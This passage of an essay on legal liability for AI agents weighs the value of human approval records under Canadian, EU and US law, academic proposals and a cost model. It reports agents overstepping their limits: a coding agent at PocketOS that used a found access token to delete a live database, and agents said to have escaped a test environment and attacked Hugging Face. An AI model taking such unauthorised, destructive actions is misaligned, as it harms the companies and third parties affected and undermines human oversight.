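A signed mandate or a complete log can establish what the clerk approved, but its value in a dispute depends on the liability rule. Some rules make a company liable for its system's action no matter who approved it, so even a perfect approval record changes little. Other rules divide the loss by fault, and under these the record can change what each party pays by tens of thousands of euros.

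### When the firm answers for its system

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt complained to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

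In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal answered that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy on the page the chatbot linked to, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. In 2026 a German court rejected Google's similar argument that users can check its AI summaries for themselves.

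An employee's approval of the chatbot's answer would not have helped Air Canada, because Moffatt would still have been misled. Likewise, the company in the payment case might pay bills for clients, and its agent might wrongly tell a client that a supplier has been paid. The company couldn't answer the client's complaint by producing a record of the clerk's approval.

These rulings are less useful in a dispute between the company and its vendor. Moffatt and Google's users were members of the public reading a business's own statements. The company bought an agent knowing it had to check the agent's proposals, and assigned a clerk to do so. The vendor therefore has a better argument that its customer could have caught the mistake, provided the screen showed the account number.

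Yao explains that a California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from offering the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If a client sued the vendor in California, the vendor couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that the clerk should have noticed the new account. AB 316 doesn't mention approval records, but it may make them more important in practice, because a defendant who can't rely on the agent's autonomy has more reason to blame the approver.

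### The EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products released after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the developer liable for damage from a defect even if the developer was careful. A deployer that only uses the product is not normally liable under the directive, but one that substantially modifies it can be.

The directive doesn't cover the 48,000 euros. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use for work. Suppose instead that an AI agent prepares repeat prescriptions for a pharmacy. It proposes ten times the correct dose, a pharmacist clicks "approve", and the patient falls ill and loses 20,000 euros in earnings.

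The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the developer holds most of the evidence. The directive helps her in several ways:

- If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as a copy of the approval screen.
- If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
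- If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

The developer can rebut each presumption. A stored copy of the screen showing the dose in red beside the patient's usual dose would be good evidence that the product wasn't defective.

The pharmacist's approval doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient, because under Article 13 a third party's conduct can't reduce the developer's liability for a defective product. The developer may be able to recover some of the money from the pharmacy under national law. If the patient had approved the dose herself on her phone, the court could reduce her compensation because of her own fault. A record showing that she had dismissed a clear warning could then cost her part of the 20,000 euros.

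The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has, and the directive doesn't require a developer to store the approval screen. The patient could rely on the presumption for complex cases, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely.

### Dividing the loss by fault

Approval records matter most when a court has to compare how careless different people were, as in an ordinary negligence case.

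Colorado has written this kind of comparison into its 2026 law on automated decisions. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the comparison applies to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law when the technology materially influenced an important decision. The law then divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The developer might bear most of the fault if the company's recruitment agent ranks older applicants lower because of how the developer trained it, but the company might bear most if it had told the agent to prefer recent graduates.

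If the recruiter in such a claim merely clicked through the agent's rankings, the approval record would show that the technology had influenced the decision. If the recruiter had read the applications and written separate reasons, the company could use the record to argue that the technology had not materially influenced the decision. But the company would then be defending a decision that was entirely its own, and couldn't easily blame the developer.

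Dividing fault between a company and its employee often makes no difference to the victim. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues discuss, the jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 percent put the employer over the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability, so the victim could collect all the damages from the employer.

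Suppose a client sues the company and the vendor under a similar rule, and the jury puts 19 percent of the fault on the clerk, 45 percent on the company and 36 percent on the vendor. The company also bears the clerk's share, so its total is 64 percent. Proof that shifts 10 points of fault from the company to the clerk leaves that total unchanged, so it doesn't help the company against the client. If the 10 points come from the vendor instead, the company's total rises to 74 percent and the vendor's share falls to 26 percent.

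The clerk's own money is at risk mainly if the company tries to recover its loss from the clerk. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), the House of Lords held that a lorry driver had to reimburse his employer for damages caused by his careless driving. British insurers later agreed not to seek such reimbursement in most cases.

German labour courts protect employees more. An employee pays nothing for slight carelessness, shares the loss with the employer for ordinary negligence, and usually pays all of it for gross negligence, unless the amount is far out of proportion to their wages. The employer has to prove the employee's fault. If the clerk in the payment case worked in Germany, the approval record could decide how much the clerk owed. A record showing that the screen left out the account number would suggest the clerk was not at fault, while one showing that the clerk dismissed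 a warning in large letters might be evidence of gross negligence.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that tort law can handle agents with a few adjustments. He compares agents to traditional products and points out that courts already deal with uncertain causes, such as when nobody knows whether better treatment would have saved a patient. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. By the same reasoning, if a proper warning would have given the clerk a 40 percent chance of stopping the payment, a court could award 40 percent of the loss, or 19,200 euros. Under the ordinary "but for" test, the company would get nothing, because the warning would probably have made no difference.

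Herbosch also wants courts to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law usually imposes strict liability for manufacturing defects, so a vendor could be liable, however careful it had been, if its agent was trained on too few fraudulent invoices. Deciding how much data is adequate is difficult because, after almost any failure, an expert could identify examples that would have helped. The vendor could therefore be insuring its customers against every mistake its agent makes.

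### Proposals that look past the approver

Charlotte Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* gives approval very little weight. She argues that having a human in the loop can shield defendants from liability. Defendants have long blamed accidents on human error, and every required approval gives them another person to blame. Suppliers also use contracts to limit their own liability and make customers supervise AI they can't understand. In her view, companies have used human supervisors instead of making their systems safe.

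Tschider proposes a statute that would make the people who design, test and govern an AI system liable and let injured people sue. In the payment case, a court would examine how the vendor had tested the agent on fraudulent invoices and responded to earlier mistakes, and would give little attention to the clerk's approval.

However, the clerk may know things that nobody outside the loop does. A clerk who has dealt with the supplier for ten years might know that it would never change banks by email, and the vendor's engineers couldn't build that knowledge into the agent. If the law put all the responsibility on them, the company would have less reason to pay for a clerk with that experience, and the vendor would have to charge every customer for the mistakes of the least careful ones.

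Nguyen and colleagues want to protect the victim when a careless party can't pay. They propose that companies and individuals that carelessly deploy or use generative AI be jointly and severally liable when they unintentionally cause an indivisible harm together. Suppose the 48,000 euros belonged to a client, a jury puts 70 percent of the fault on the company and 30 percent on the vendor, and the company is bankrupt. The client could collect only 14,400 euros from the vendor if each party owed just its own share, but could collect all 48,000 from the vendor under joint and several liability.

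Nevada and Oregon normally limit each defendant's liability to its own share, but they already make similar exceptions for harm from hazardous substances. Nguyen and colleagues also cite the EU's directive, under which businesses liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable. They concede that the rule could burden small AI companies and slow their work. It would also not help a victim whom jurors had wrongly blamed, as some jurors did in their experiment.

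The wording creates a more serious risk for approvers. A clerk who carelessly approves an agent's payment is arguably a careless user of generative AI. If the employer were bankrupt and the vendor were not at fault, the client might seek the whole amount from the clerk. An exception for employees doing their jobs would remove this risk and still let the client collect from the employer or the vendor.

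Under this proposal, approval records would matter less once a victim had proved that both businesses were careless. They would still matter if the vendor paid the 48,000 euros and then tried to recover the company's share, though it would recover little if the company were bankrupt.

### Proposals that rely on the log

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using the AI's own workings as evidence of human fault. They treat the agent's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as one for foresight, and its safety features as one for care. A court would then graph how the developer, the company that adapted the model, the deployer and the user had influenced the result, and divide responsibility among them.

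Suppose the payment agent had calculated an 80 percent chance that the new account was fraudulent, but the screen did not show this figure. The prediction would suggest that the system's makers could have foreseen the fraud, and the missing warning would suggest careless screen design. The clerk's approval would be one point on the graph, and would carry little blame because the clerk never saw the prediction.

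However, a prediction inside the software doesn't prove that any person at the vendor foresaw the harm. The method could also punish the wrong developers, because only agents that check payments for fraud leave evidence of foresight. Unless courts treated the lack of a prediction as a possible failure of care, developers would be safer building agents that didn't look for fraud.

Mukherjee and Chang mention a Roman rule for masters who let an enslaved person manage a fund. The master was fully liable for deals he had directly ordered, but liable only up to the fund's value for other deals connected with managing it. A modern equivalent might make a company fully liable for a payment its clerk had approved in detail, but limit its liability for other payments to the AI agent's budget. This would give companies a reason to keep budgets small and to avoid approving payments in detail.

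Yao relies most on the log. His framework asks where the agent departed from what the person had authorised, and his four questions would work like this in the payment case:

| Yao's question | Answer for the 48,000-euro payment |
|---|---|
| Had a person given the agent an overall objective? | Yes, to pay the company's suppliers |
| Does a logged chain of steps connect the objective to the harmful act? | Yes, the agent read an invoice and prepared a payment |
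| Was the act within the agent's stated abilities and permissions? | Only if the agent had permission to pay new accounts |
| Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? | The clerk confirmed it, but perhaps without seeing the account number |

Yao would require an agent to describe a high-risk action before asking for approval. If the screen showed only the supplier's name and the amount, the vendor would have failed in that duty even though the clerk clicked to approve. If it also showed the new account and a warning, the clerk would be more like a professional who accepts an adviser's bad recommendation without questioning it, and more of the fault would fall on the company's side.

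Under the framework, a user who knowingly turns off confirmations may also take on more fault, but only if the choice was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. A general setting such as "send replies autonomously" wouldn't excuse an agent that published false accusations about someone.

Yao compares a user who sets only a goal to a client who hires an independent contractor. The client usually isn't liable for the contractor's careless methods, and Yao would likewise often hold the developer or deployer, rather than the user, liable for an agent's methods. But an injured person can't sue an agent as they could a contractor. Users could also reduce their liability under this approach by giving vague instructions. A manager who tells the agent to "sort out the invoices" controls its methods less than one who writes ten detailed rules, and so could bear less of the fault. To prevent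 this, courts would need to treat a dangerously vague instruction as careless in itself.

Under Yao's framework, missing logs wouldn't defeat a claim. A court could assume the logs would have been unfavourable to the party that controlled the logging, or make that party disprove the claim. This goes further than current American law, which penalises parties for losing evidence they should have kept but usually not for failing to create it. The rule wouldn't apply to a log with an undetectable false or missing entry, because the log would look complete.

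Permission records are central to the 2025 proposal for authenticated delegation by Tobin South and colleagues. Each agent would carry credentials that identify the agent, the person it acts for and the limits of its authority, which others could check before dealing with it. This would make it much harder for a company to deny having authorised its agent. But a valid credential shows only that someone delegated authority, and a company could issue one that allowed payments to anybody. If courts treated the credential as proof of careful supervision, it would protect the company even when the permission was too broad.

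### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI companies careful. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this approach to lead to conflicts over who pays.

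Existing law may leave victims of some harms with no one to sue. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent breaks into a computer without being told to. Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that no one would be liable under current law. This challenges Herbosch's view that tort law needs only adjustments, though a negligence claim doesn't require intent and might succeed where a hacking claim fails.

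Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, rejects the idea that agents act independently of the companies behind them. In September 2026 he called an agent a tool and said that "audit trails tell the real story", according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Zweifel-Keegan, a commentator, infers that companies will in effect need unalterable logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits were enforced. Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws.

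Ferguson's comparison with a tool works best when the person asked for what the tool did. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which nobody asked for what the agent did. A coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, when it had trouble with a login credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. Brinsa argues that responsibility should fall on whoever wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. For PocketOS, a useful record would show who created a token that could delete live data and who left it where the agent could find it.

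The FTC can also act against deceptive claims. If a payment company advertises that "a person reviews every payment" while its clerks approve payments without looking at them, its approval log could become evidence against it.

Members of Congress want to go further than the White House. Senator Josh Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Pressure grew after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

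Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A Taiwanese news summary gives more of the bill's terms (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee describes the AI LEAD Act, and another from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) describes the AI AGENT Act.

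| Proposal | Main rule | Likely role of an approval record |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | An operator is liable if it knows its agent will recklessly cause hacking damage; a developer is liable if it fails to take reasonable precautions and knew or should have known that its agent could hack | Could prove what the operator knew |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan's draft) | Developers are liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | Little effect on whether the developer is liable |
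| AI LEAD Act | Developers face product liability claims, including for defective design and failure to warn | Could show what warning the user received |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | Agents owe their users a duty of loyalty | Could show whether the user knew of a conflict of interest |

The Hawley–Murphy bill could discourage careful approval. If an engineer reads and approves a command that breaks into another company's server, the record of that approval is strong evidence of knowledge. An operator that lets its agent run without approvals may have no such record. A prosecutor could still try to prove knowledge from earlier incidents, but the operator that reviewed its agent's commands would have created more evidence against itself. The bill's rule for developers avoids this problem by also covering what they should have known.

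Warner's duty of loyalty would raise a different question, whether the user was told about the developer's conflict of interest before approving. Suppose a shopping agent recommends an expensive hotel because the hotel pays its developer a commission, and the user approves the booking. In ordinary agency law, a client's consent excuses disloyalty only if the agent has disclosed the important facts. If courts applied the same principle to Warner's bill, the approval would protect the developer only if the approval screen had shown the commission.

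### Does credit for approvals buy care or signatures?

Supporters of giving weight to approval records argue that companies need an incentive to supervise their agents. If a careful company and a careless one pay the same after an accident, the careful one has spent money on reviewers for nothing. Critics answer that a signature is far cheaper than a review, so companies will pay people to sign without reviewing. Both arguments are partly right, and a hypothetical numerical example shows when each holds.

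Suppose a company makes 100,000 payments a year for its clients, and two of them are frauds of 48,000 euros each. Clerks cost 30 euros an hour. They can click through the payments in three seconds each, which costs 2,500 euros a year and stops 10 percent of the frauds. Or they can spend 33 seconds on each, which costs 27,500 euros and stops 75 percent. The table gives the company's expected yearly cost, including what it owes its clients.

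| Liability rule | Quick clicks | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays the whole loss | €88,900 | €51,500 |
| Any approval halves what it owes | €45,700 | €39,500 |
| Any approval cuts what it owes by three quarters | €24,100 | €33,500 |
| Only a proven full review halves what it owes | €88,900 | €39,500 |

The critics are right about the third rule, under which the company saves 9,400 euros by collecting signatures instead of doing a full review. Signatures become the cheaper option once an approval reduces liability by about 60 percent. With a smaller reduction, the company is still better off doing a full review, though clients bear more of the loss than they would with no reduction.

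Under the first rule, the company already chooses the full review because it has to pay for the frauds it misses. Having fewer accidents is enough of a reward, so the supporters are wrong that care needs a separate one, and no court has to examine the approval log. The credit in the last row doesn't change the company's choice and only moves 12,000 euros of the remaining loss to the clients.

But the first rule works only if clients notice their losses and claim. If only one in three does, quick clicks cost the company 31,300 euros and a full review costs 35,500, so even full liability no longer makes review worthwhile. A rule that frees the company from liability when it proves it carried out a full review would cut the cost of review to 27,500 euros, making it the cheaper choice again. Negligence law does roughly the same for a company that proves it took reasonable care.

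Such a rule depends on telling a full review from a quick one, and approval records are poor evidence of the difference. In Anthropic's test, most people approved a plainly dangerous command, and each of those approvals would have looked valid in a log. If courts often mistake quick approvals for full reviews, the fourth rule becomes much like the second or third. Companies would also learn which signs of care courts accept and produce them as cheaply as possible.

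No one has shown how companies respond to these rules. Nguyen and colleagues tested jurors, and the other proposals rest on legal and economic argument. Two court cases are discouraging because the organisations pointed to human decisions that they couldn't show were real. Uber cited its reviewers in Krakow without showing what they had contributed, and the Post Office relied on signatures that its own system had forced people to give.

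A court could reduce the benefit a company gets from empty signatures by asking for evidence that is hard to fake, such as how many planted test invoices its clerks caught. A company whose clerks caught eight out of ten would have a fair claim to credit for its supervision. It would deserve none if they caught one out of ten and it did nothing in response, even if it had a signature for all 100,000 payments.

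The same evidence should separately affect the clerk's position. A good detection rate shows that the company's clerks usually had the means to spot a fraud, which makes it fairer to ask why this clerk missed one. If the rate is poor, which suggests that the screen or the workload would have led most people to miss the fraud, the company should find it hard to recover the 48,000 euros from the clerk who happened to be on duty.
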